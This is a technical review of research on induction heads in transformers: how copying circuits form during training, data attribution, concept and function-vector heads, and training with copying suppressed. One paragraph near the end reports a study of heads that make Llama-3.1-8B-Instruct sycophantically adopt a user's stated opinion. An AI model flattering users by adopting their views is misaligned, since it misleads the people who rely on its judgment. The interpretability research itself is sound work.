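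Two things can happen together without being connected, so they also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head has an extra trainable number $\alpha$ that mixes the key at each position with the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},\qquad 0\le\sigma(\alpha)\le 1 .$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested a modified transformer in which each attention key mixes the keys of the current and previous tokens, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. With this change, in-context learning developed in one-layer models, and earlier than usual in two-layer ones. The associative-memory account predicts this result, but so does any theory in which the circuit needs a previous-token head.

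"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that switching off the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning, and it therefore rates its evidence on these models as strong. It rates the evidence for small models with MLPs as medium, and it reports no such tests on large models. It also rates the smeared-key evidence as weak for large models, because that architecture was trained with only one or two layers.

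These grades concern what induction heads contribute to a model, not how they form during training. The large models also provide poor evidence about the order of events, because Olsson and colleagues saved them only at steps that double each time. Three successive snapshots were at about 1.1, 2.1 and, for most model sizes, 4.3 billion tokens. Only the last lies inside the window where the changes occurred.

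### Formulas for the first weights

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for what each weight matrix contains early in training on real text, with all the matrices trained together. The model has $L$ attention layers, each with one merged key-query matrix, one value matrix and a set of biases for relative positions. A single output matrix $W_O$ turns the final residual vector into logits. The model has no MLPs, and its tokens are one-hot vectors, so the residual stream has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary.

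Three statistics of the training text determine the weights:

- The bigram statistic is $\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j|i)-P(i)/N$, where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. It is large if $i$ is common and $j$ often follows it.
- The interchangeability statistic $\bar B^\top\bar B$ is large for two common words that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
- The context statistic $\bar\Phi_{ij}$ measures how often $j$ appears anywhere before $i$, as "pond" does before "fish".

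Suppose every matrix starts at zero. The first step then changes only $W_O$, because nothing that attention does can reach the output yet. It adds $\eta\bar B$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This is the gradient that Bietti and colleagues derive for a single memory, at the point where every candidate still has probability $1/N$. Now that $W_O$ is no longer zero, the second step can change the value matrices, and the third step can change the key-query matrices. After $s$ steps, the leading terms are as follows:

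| Matrix | Leading term | First changes | Coefficient after 5 steps of size 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $s\eta\,\bar B$ | Step 1 | 0.025 |
| Value, in every layer | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$ | Step 2 | 0.00025 |
| Key-query, in every layer | $\big(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\big)\eta^4\,\bar Q$ | Step 3 | 0.00000002 |

$\bar Q$ combines all three statistics. It is large for two tokens if an earlier occurrence of one helps predict what follows the other.

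The theorem also allows small random starting values, but it covers very little training. For sequences of length $T$, it requires $\eta\ge 1/T$ and $L\le\sqrt T/4$, and holds for

$$s\;\le\;\frac1\eta\,\min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\;\frac{1}{12L}\right).$$

With three layers, 200 tokens and steps of size 0.005, the guarantee covers five steps. Even over those steps, it barely constrains the key-query matrices. The theorem allows an error of $13s^5\eta^5T$, which is at least $13s^5\eta^4$ because $\eta\ge1/T$. This exceeds the leading term, so a matrix of zeros would also satisfy the bound.

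In experiments, the formulas describe the weights for hundreds of times longer than the theorem covers. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by language models, using only the 3,000 most common words. Over 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps, the cosine similarity between predicted and trained weights never fell below 0.998. With steps ten times as large, the similarity was still above 0.7 for every matrix at the end of training, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

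Im and colleagues then removed each leading term from the model trained with large steps. Removing the bigram term from $W_O$ raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than guessing at random among the 3,000 words. Removing the leading term from a value matrix raised the loss by about 0.8 to 1.2, while removing the leading term from a key-query matrix raised it by at most 0.012. Evidently, the model at this stage mostly averaged the earlier text, with little selection between positions.

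The early key-query matrices differ from those of an induction head in two ways. They are the same in every layer, whereas the two layers of the induction circuit store different pairs. They also favour words that predict the next token across the whole corpus, such as "pond" when "fish" might follow, regardless of which words have followed which in the current text. Small starting values may be part of the reason. In the simplified model, large random value matrices turn "Captain" into a separate tag before any training, but a model that starts near zero has to learn its tags.

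### Bigrams first, then induction

Conclusion (2), that models learn global bigrams before the induction circuit, has good support on natural text. In Im and colleagues' model, $W_O$ stores bigrams from the first step, and after five steps its coefficient is about a million times that of the key-query matrices. Olsson and colleagues saw the same order in their models' behaviour. Until the bump, the loss of their small multi-layer models followed that of a one-layer model, which can use bigrams but cannot form an induction circuit. In that period, predictions also did not improve beyond about 50 tokens of context, so the models made little use of distant repeats.

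The most direct way to check the order in which models learn bigrams and form induction heads would be to measure bigram predictions and induction scores at the same checkpoints of a large model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite the order reported by Olsson's and Bietti's teams but do not measure it. They point out that few public models have early enough checkpoints. Pythia does, but the first checkpoint of OLMo, another open model family, comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) tracks induction heads through checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, but it uses copying and attention scores, which do not show when the models learned bigrams.

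### The order of the three matrices

According to conclusion (3), the model learns the output matrix first, then the second-layer key-query matrix, then the first-layer one. The formulas of Im and colleagues support the first part of this order, because the output and value matrices both change before any key-query matrix. But the formulas are the same for every layer, so they don't show which layer's key-query matrix the model learns first.

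Some evidence on the layers comes from Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They retrained four small Pythia models on the original data, saved them often, and chose a window of training steps that covers the rise of one head of each type:

| Model | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0–1,199 | 1,000–1,999 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,099 | 0–1,199 |
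| Pythia-70M | 0–899 | 0–999 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–699 | 0–799 |

In each model, the window for the previous-token head ends first. This can be consistent with conclusion (3), which gives the reverse order for the weights, because the windows depend on attention patterns, which need not develop in the same order. In the three-step theorem, $W_K^2$ stores its pairs before the previous-token head exists, but the second layer's attention becomes sharp only after that head starts to work. An induction score would therefore rise last even if training followed the predicted order.

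Previous-token heads also have other uses in natural text, such as letting later layers predict from the last two words, so they could develop before any induction head uses them. The order in which the two key-query matrices develop remains untested on natural text. Testing it would require recall scores for both matrices at closely spaced checkpoints.

### Repetition in the training data

The first half of conclusion (4) is that few, rare or random triggers slow learning. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by estimating how much each training sample contributes to a given head. They use an influence function,

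$$I(z)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the right token in repeated random sequences, and $H$ approximates the curvature of the loss. They take all gradients with respect to the head's own parameters only.

They then retrained the models after removing or duplicating the most influential samples, which made up at most about 10% of the total. Removing these samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form faster. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, code, database rows, and meaningless strings that repeat the same four characters. Artificial samples with similar patterns raised induction scores by 10% to 16% at the end of the window.

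However, no small set of samples triggers induction heads. Chen and colleagues found that influential samples were spread evenly over training, not clustered around the sudden rise in induction scores. Scores still rose when they replaced the samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100 or 1,900 to 2,000, and when they masked a random 95% of the samples in that window. These results are consistent with the associative-memory account, in which every repeated pair changes the weights in roughly the same direction. In that account, the sudden rise needs no special data, because each part of the circuit learns slowly until the others work.

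Aoyama and colleagues provide an estimate of what a smaller batch should cost. They trained GPT-2-style models on web text and added public Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before induction heads emerge was close to

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

with $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence. Model size made no significant difference. By this formula, a batch one twentieth as large needs about three times as many updates, so masking 95% of the samples should slow the heads without stopping them. If every update followed the population gradient, as in the three-step theorem, the batch size would not matter.

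The formula gives about 390 updates for Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is plausible for Pythia-160M, but the induction head in Pythia-14M began to form only around step 1,000. The smallest model that Aoyama and colleagues used had 50 million parameters, so model size may still matter in smaller models.

They also measured how much repetition an induction head needs. They generated sequences from the bigram statistics of web text and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of positions where a token occurs again after an earlier pair "A B". Reliability is the probability that B follows A this time too. Across 60 small models, the boundary between success and failure was roughly

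$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 10%, this requires a reliability of about 37%, and at 1% it requires about 89%. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, but not with a frequency of 30% and a reliability of 10%, although both settings contain the same number of repeated pairs.

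Global bigrams are a likely explanation. If a word's two usual successors have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and all others are rare, two occurrences of the word share a successor about 10% of the time by chance. At a reliability of 10%, the model therefore learns nothing from the earlier occurrence that it could not learn from the bigram alone. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* similarly notes that pure bigram sequences often lack the consistent repeats an induction head needs. In the trigger task, reliability is always 100%, so conclusion (4) captures the effect of rare repeats but not of unreliable ones.

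One result from Aoyama and colleagues appears to conflict with the three-step theorem. No head developed the induction attention pattern when each token was independent of the one before, apart from the imposed repeats, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. The theorem uses this kind of data, with independent tokens and one repeated pair. The conflict may be partly due to how induction was measured, since other scores did show some induction-like behaviour. It may also mean that learning bigrams helps the circuit form, rather than merely preceding it.

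The second half of conclusion (4), that uniform outputs generalize better, has not been comparably tested on natural text. The nearest evidence is about whether heads form, not how well they generalize, and it favors non-uniform word frequencies. Aoyama and colleagues compared several synthetic languages near the boundary, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%. Heads formed only in the language that had both word categories and a few very common words, as real text does. They did not form in any language with uniform word frequencies.

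### When repetition helps

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show that timing also matters. They retrained Pythia-14M, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they sampled many nearby weight settings and measured how strongly the losses on two tokens varied together. They used sequences that had no tokens in common and whose second half repeated the first, such as "A B … A B" and "C D … C D".

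As the induction heads formed, the losses on repeated tokens in different sequences suddenly became strongly linked, while losses on the other tokens did not. The induction scores started to rise just before the link appeared. If the model had learned each repeated pair separately, this link would not be expected. Some link is expected under the memory account, because "A" and "C" have separate pairs in $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ but share the previous-token head. The measurement does not show whether the shared part is that head or something more general.

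In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model on web text and other sources. For 500 steps at a time, they gave four times the usual weight to tokens that repeat an earlier bigram. The effect depended on when they did this:

| Start of the extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 steps or so | Delayed, or no stable heads |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
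| Steps 4,000 and 5,000 | Formed as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

This contradicts the simplest reading of conclusion (4), that more copying examples should help from the first step, when $W_O^2$ starts to learn. This may be because many repeated bigrams in ordinary text are common phrases like "of the". Giving them extra weight early in training would strengthen the stored association first, and Musat and colleagues proved that a stronger stored association weakens the gradient on the induction circuit. Repeating the experiment with only rare bigrams would test this explanation. Chen and colleagues' results do not conflict with it, because they took samples from different stages of training but always used them near when the heads form.

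### Competition late in training

Conclusion (6), that $W_O^2$ and the bigram memory $W_F$ compete late in training and both get slightly worse, has the least evidence. In language models, evidence from the context can conflict with other evidence. For example, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before the first "Mrs Potter", and Olsson and colleagues found that their model became worse at predicting "Potter" there once it had induction heads. This is a conflict between predictions that appears as soon as the heads form, so it does not show that the stored pairs get worse later.

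Other observations fit a gradual decline but don't establish one. In the public Pythia-14M checkpoints, Lee and colleagues saw the link between repeated tokens strengthen until about step 30,000 and then weaken. In Pythia-160M, Chen and colleagues saw an induction head's score fall by 0.26 after they changed the training data, a large drop given that a fully formed head scores around 0.5. In either case, an MLP could have taken over some of the copying, as $W_F$ seems to do in the simplified model, but so could another attention head. Distinguishing these explanations would require tracking a single head's stored pairs late in training and measuring how much the later MLPs add to the retrieved token's logit.

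### Testing for stored pairs in a large model

Conclusion (1), that the trained matrices hold the predicted pairs, is the centre of the memory account and the hardest to test. Olsson and colleagues could explain induction heads from their weights only in small attention-only models. One of their signs of copying was that a head's value-output matrix, expressed in terms of tokens, has mostly positive eigenvalues. A memory that pairs every token with itself does have positive eigenvalues, but so do other matrices. Take

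$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where each column holds the scores that one input token gives to the two possible outputs. Both eigenvalues are 1, yet the second token gives the first a score of 2 and itself only 1. Its memory recall score would be 50%.

A head may also continue repeated patterns by arithmetic on positions, and Olsson and colleagues report signs of this in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The induction head's key-query matrix would link positions, so a recall score based on tags could be close to zero.

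Im and colleagues compared their formulas with a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, over its first 512 training steps. Agreement was strong early on in every layer, except for attention in the first layer, and then faded, starting with the earlier layers. This is good evidence that corpus statistics shape the weights early in training, even in a model with MLPs and many heads. But the comparison cannot test conclusion (1), for two reasons. First, they fed the model one token at a time, so no token had a predecessor and no tag such as "after Captain" could arise. Second, they compared covariance matrices, which don't show which tokens are paired. With one-hot vectors, a matrix that links each token to itself has the same covariance as one that links each token to a different partner.

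A direct test would have to use the vectors the head receives, because the embeddings change during training. For each token, one could average the head's input over many positions that follow that token, and subtract the average over all positions. This would estimate the token's tag, such as "after Captain", no matter which earlier heads wrote it. The recall score would then measure how often the current token's query ranks its own tag first, after normalization and any rotation for position.

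When embeddings overlap, the recall score can understate what the matrix stores. If the query for "Monday" ranks "after Tuesday" slightly above "after Monday", the score counts a complete failure, although the matrix may hold both pairs. The test should therefore also report how far the right tag is from the top, and whether the tags ranked above it belong to similar words. Finding where the pairs are stored would also require restoring the head's initial key-query matrix and switching off heads in groups.

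Even a perfect score would not prove that a matrix consists of the predicted pairs. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million entries, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion pairs, so many different lists of pair strengths produce the same matrix. A test can establish how the matrix responds to the vectors it receives and whether removing that response makes copying fail. Olsson et al. and Im et al. each supply parts of this test, but neither runs it, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done so in a large language model.

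## Copying by meaning rather than by token

The memory account explains how a model repeats a pair of tokens that has already occurred, but language models also continue patterns whose earlier instance matches only in meaning. For example, a model given a French sentence and the beginning of its English translation can supply the next English word even if that word has not appeared in the text. Olsson and colleagues write such patterns as $[A^*][B^*]\dots[A]\to[B]$, where $A^*$ is similar to $A$, and $B^*$ to $B$, in some vector space. They suggested that induction heads complete these patterns too, and that this accounts for most in-context learning in large models. If other heads complete them instead, a theory of exact copying explains a much smaller part of what language models learn.

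### Four kinds of copying

The term "fuzzy copying" covers behaviours that differ in what a head has to match and in what it has to output:

| Behaviour | Example | What has to match | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | "cat purred … cat" → "purred" | The same token | The attended token |
| Near-match copying | "cat purred … kitten" → "purred" | A similar token | The attended token |
| Whole-word copying | "the waxwing … the" → "waxwing" | The context before the word | A word of several tokens, as one unit |
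| Rule-following | "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" → "dry" | Examples of the same rule | A word that may not occur in the text |

Translation can combine the last three. By contrast, the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" contains nothing that means "Cairo", so the model has to supply the answer from its weights.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which presents a synthetic task for studying induction, treats the kind of match and the kind of output as separate design choices. It also warns that a model can memorize a fixed, finite set of match tokens and learn a circuit that works only for those tokens. The constructed memory $W_K^2$ is a circuit of this kind and stores one pair for each possible trigger.

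Olsson and colleagues illustrated fuzzy copying with three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters. All three passed their tests for induction heads on repeated random tokens:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | Behaviour on structured text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names and phrases from *Harry Potter* |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the counterpart of the next word in another language |
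| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to an earlier line with the same template |

Olsson and colleagues tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "January bird", each followed by a number identifying its template. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar prompts, about 65% of its attention went to the right positions. The translation head's low copying score suggests that it does not simply promote the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. They call these examples anecdotal and could not explain them from the weights.

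### What stored pairs do with a near match

Suppose the text contains "cat purred" and the current token is "kitten". In the simplified model, $W_K^2$ links the tag "after cat" to the embedding of "cat". If the pair has strength $\beta$, the position of "purred" gets the score

$$\beta\; w_E(\text{kitten})^\top w_E(\text{cat}).$$

With near-orthogonal embeddings this is close to zero, so "kitten" is no better at finding "cat" than any unrelated word would be. Learned embeddings can overlap. If their cosine is $c$, the strength is 10 and $n$ unrelated tokens all score zero, the matching position receives a share $e^{10c}/(e^{10c}+n)$ of the attention:

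| Cosine $c$ | Attention, 200 unrelated tokens | Attention, 2,000 unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.84 | 96% | 69% |
| 1 (exact match) | 99% | 92% |

This example is only an illustration, because the strength and the number of tokens are assumptions. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did measure one of the cosines, 0.84 between "National" with and without a leading space, in a model with a billion parameters. They also found that at a cosine cutoff of 0.3, an average token has only about four neighbours, so a cosine of 0.6 may be uncommon among input embeddings. Earlier layers could still bring related words closer together before they reach an induction head.

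The effect is larger if the tags overlap too. A random value-output matrix roughly preserves inner products, so "after cat" and "after kitten" would also have a cosine of about 0.6. Both stored pairs would then contribute to the score between the query "kitten" and the tag "after cat", which would be $10\,(0.6+0.6)=12$. The exact match, "after kitten", would score $10\,(1+0.36)=13.6$ and so get only about five times as much attention. Training could widen this gap by adjusting the strengths.

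Near matches also fare worse as the text gets longer, as the last column of the table shows. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) identifies 16 heads that read distant text, and these heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes another kind of soft matching, in which a trained model divides its attention between full and partial matches of the preceding tokens. A partial match shares fewer tokens, but the shared tokens are identical, so this matching does not depend on similarity of meaning.

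Overlapping embeddings affect where a head attends more than what it outputs, because the output memory $W_O^2$ pairs each token with itself. Suppose a head attends fully to the French word "chat", and the output embeddings of "chat" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.6. A strength of 10 then adds 10 to the logit of "chat" and 6 to that of "cat", which makes "chat" about 55 times as likely as "cat". Similarity could therefore supply candidate translations, but something else would have to favour English. If another component added 5 to the logit of every English word, "cat" would lead "chat" by 11 to 10.

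### Heads that copy whole words

Multi-token words are a further difficulty, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues looked for heads that copy such words as units. They gave two scores to every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

For the concept copying score, they repeated a string of random tokens and placed a word such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", after the first copy. The second copy ended with "w" alone. They recorded a head's output at the token just before this second "w" and inserted it into a prompt whose first half had different random tokens. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax". A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax", so a high score suggests that the head's output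 already contains information about the rest of the word. For the token copying score, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the rise in the probability of the next token.

Few heads ranked high on both scores. In Llama-3-8b the two scores were uncorrelated, and in the other three models they were negatively correlated. Token heads attended to the token they were about to copy, while concept heads tended to attend to the last token of the coming word. For example, at the "the" just before "windowpane" was repeated, a token head in Llama-2-7b attended to the earlier "window" and a concept head to the earlier "ane". Earlier research had found that models gather information about a word at its last token, so a head that retrieves the meaning of a whole word should attend there.

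The effects of single heads were small, however. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, and the next best by about a tenth of that. The stronger evidence comes from removing heads in groups, by replacing their outputs with averages. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the translation, synonym or antonym of each, and tested the last item. In two control tasks, the second list repeated the first exactly, using either English words or random tokens. In Llama-2-7b the results were:

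| Heads removed | Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Copying random tokens | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept heads | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| Token heads | Little change | Fails | Little change |

The model can still copy English words when either concept heads or token heads are removed, because either kind can copy them. When each word was a single token, removing concept heads did less damage to translation, so token heads may help translate such words. The task also tests whether a head can change what it outputs more than whether it can find an approximate match, since each word has the same number in both lists and a head could find the right item by matching the number exactly.

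Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, though removing concept heads from OLMo also impaired its copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also impaired performance on the meaning-based tasks. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that Pythia's two kinds of copying may not have fully separated, since it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion.

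They also asked the models to repeat whole sentences after removing 32 token heads, about 3% of all heads in Llama-2-7b. The model began to paraphrase. It kept most of the content of a sentence by Nabokov but dropped the words "not without pleasure" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. These are selected examples, and the other models' versions of the code either were not equivalent to the original or repeated part of it. Pythia's paraphrase of the sentence changed its meaning, though its output was much closer to the original when only 16 heads were removed.

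Another experiment separated the meaning of a word from its language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", which it would not have done if the heads had merely promoted the Spanish or Italian token. The effect was strongest when they inserted the outputs of about 80 heads.

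*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied the same distinction to pronouns, where a model has to use the pronoun introduced for a person with a given occupation when the text also contains a different pronoun. Removing a small set of concept-level heads caused large and consistent drops in accuracy. This suggests that such heads can retrieve a pairing from the text, in addition to the words of a list.

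### Heads that represent relations and tasks

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that promote a word related to the one they attend to. If a text describes a pen used for writing, such a head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "writing". For each token $k$ in the preceding text, let $p_k$ be the probability that the head's output alone would give it, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities. The relation index for the related token $o$ is

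$$a=\frac{\max(0,\,p_o-\bar p)}{\sum_k \max(0,\,p_k-\bar p)},$$

or the share of all above-average promotion that goes to that token. In InternLM2-1.8B, some heads scored close to 0.3 for the relations between a verb and its subject or object. An arbitrary token in place of the related one gave scores below 0.1. For relations between entities in scientific abstracts, such as "used for" or "part of", between 5 and 15 heads stood out for each relation.

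A memory of pairs could produce some of this behavior if it linked "pen" to "writing" instead of to "pen". That would not be enough in the tests on scientific abstracts, where Ren and colleagues replaced every entity with a capital letter. A fixed matrix cannot encode in advance that A is used for B, so earlier layers must have added information about B to the vector at A or to the vector at the current position. The term "induction" is rather loose here, because these heads need not find an earlier occurrence of the current token.

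Ren and colleagues trained a second model and saved it every 200 steps. Copying scores began to rise at about step 200. The relation index of some heads rose only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, when the model was also learning to infer classification rules from examples. At about that time, other heads' copying scores began to fall. These are correlations in one model of about a billion parameters, and Ren and colleagues did not remove the heads to test whether the model needed them to infer the rules.

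To follow a rule, a model must also work out what the rule is. Some heads output a function vector, which represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Adding the function vector for antonyms while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it produce antonyms. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads for each role did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the function-vector heads also typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing one kind could also remove some of the other.

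To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads that were not among the top function-vector heads and, separately, function-vector heads that were not among the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples about as much as removing random heads did, while removing the function-vector heads lowered it much more. On the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. Induction heads can therefore be important for predicting ordinary text while contributing little to few-shot tasks.

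In translation, concept heads copy a word's meaning, and function-vector heads influence the output language. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. This is the language preference that was missing from the example of "chat" and "cat", although it is not known whether the heads produce it simply by raising the logits of English words. The division is incomplete, because the method failed to switch the output from Chinese to Italian, and the strongest concept head in each Llama model was also its strongest function-vector head.

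*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study identified heads that cause the model to adopt an opinion stated by the user. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed both tests for induction heads, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them. The same opinion heads caused the model to adopt the user's answer even when the user described it without using any of its tokens.

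### Training with copying suppressed

Şahin and colleagues tested during training whether a model needs exact copying to develop these abilities, which removing heads from a finished model cannot show. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same text. In "Captain Okafor slept while Captain Okafor", the second "Okafor" is left out. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

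The billion-parameter model trained with HAPAX was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens than an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% with random omissions and 13.3% with HAPAX. This is strong evidence that repeated pairs in the text cause models to learn exact copying, as the memory account assumes.

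HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. At every position that still counts toward the loss, any token that followed the current token earlier in the text is the wrong answer. If a head attends to such a token, the gradient on its output memory weakens the link from that token to the same token as output. The memory account therefore predicts that some heads should learn to suppress repeats. Şahin and colleagues found such suppression in six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

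They then tested 34 tasks whose answers the model has to generate, including translation, antonyms and capitals, with five examples in each prompt. Because some tasks have few possible answers, the right one can appear among the examples by chance, so they repeated the tests with such examples excluded:

| Average accuracy | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, all examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
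| 1 billion parameters, answer excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, all examples | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, answer excluded | 18.4% | 30.3% |
| Translation only, 1 billion parameters | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Translation only, 2.8 billion parameters | 9.6% | 13.3% |

The models still learned these tasks when exact copying was suppressed, and when the answer was excluded, both 1-billion-parameter models began to improve at about the same time. The HAPAX models' higher scores do not necessarily mean that they understand the rules better, because an ordinary model may have lost points by copying a wrong answer from the examples, which HAPAX discourages.

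A stricter version also left out of the loss any pair whose tokens each had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with those of an earlier pair. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and cut accuracy on random repeats by 89%. The average over all 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, but translation rose to 7.9%. Translation therefore does not seem to depend on practice with near-identical tokens. But a French word and its English counterpart may have a cosine similarity below 0.3, so the filter could have left many bilingual pairs in the loss.

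Concept heads and function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, with concept scores much like those of the ordinary model. But HAPAX removes only the reward for repeating tokens. Paraphrases and translations in the training text still contributed to the loss, so training still rewarded copying meaning. Some exact copying also survived. Most of the results come from one HAPAX run and one ordinary run, though two further pairs with different random seeds showed similar trends.

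### One circuit or several

Olsson and colleagues argue for a single circuit by treating literal copying as a special case. Translating English into English, for example, is copying. A head could repeat tokens when it reads their embeddings directly, and copy by meaning when earlier layers have given related words similar vectors. The mathematics allows this because a key-query memory that is a multiple of the identity, as in the proof by Muşat and colleagues, scores two vectors by their inner product, whether they represent tokens or meanings. Feucht and colleagues found heads in Llama-2-7b that attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word.

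Changes during training provide some further support. Several of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7b scored high on token copying earlier in training, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start as induction heads, but never the reverse. In their Pythia models, induction heads emerged at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. They conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions, and that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. The first conjecture does not account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores, and the second does not easily explain why removing such heads does so much damage.

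The removal experiments favour separate mechanisms, at least in fully trained models. If one set of heads performed both kinds of copying, removing it should damage both, but in Llama-2-7b each kind still worked after the other's heads were removed. The HAPAX results also show that rule-following can develop without the sudden formation of many strong induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80% at some point in training, but only one did under HAPAX.

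These results are stronger evidence against a shared set of heads than against a shared method. Two separate heads could both match a query with a key and then copy a vector, one using vectors for tokens and the other vectors for words. They could also depend on the same earlier heads. In the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, removing just two previous-token heads brought accuracy almost to zero, while HAPAX models were less sensitive to this removal. Concept heads are best understood as a separate set that may use the same basic operation as token heads. Function-vector heads are harder to explain this way because they output a representation of a task, which no single position in the text needs to contain.

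### What a theory of training would have to include

Each kind of copying requires the simplified model to regain different parts of a full transformer:

| Behaviour | What the simplified model would need | Theory of how training produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Nothing more | Yes, for simplified models |
| Near-match copying | Trainable embeddings | Only for separate parts of the process |
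| Whole-word copying | Nonlinear MLPs and more layers before the induction head | Only for matching several exact tokens |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | All of these, and several heads per layer | None known |

A theory of near-match copying may be achievable. The proof by Muşat and colleagues yields a head that would match similar vectors, but its training data consist of independent random vectors, so no two words are similar. The interchangeability statistic of Im and colleagues does link similar words, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues show how embeddings can acquire a geometry. A combined theory would have to track how the embeddings change while the key-query matrices learn to match them.

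Handling whole words requires more than similarity, because the vector at the end of "waxwing" has to represent that combination of tokens and not just their sum. A linear memory cannot distinguish all such combinations. Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that, with an MLP, training can select which preceding tokens to match, but their circuit still compares the tokens one by one. Muşat and colleagues left out MLPs because their task did not need them, so their proof cannot show how a word's meaning comes to be stored at its last token.

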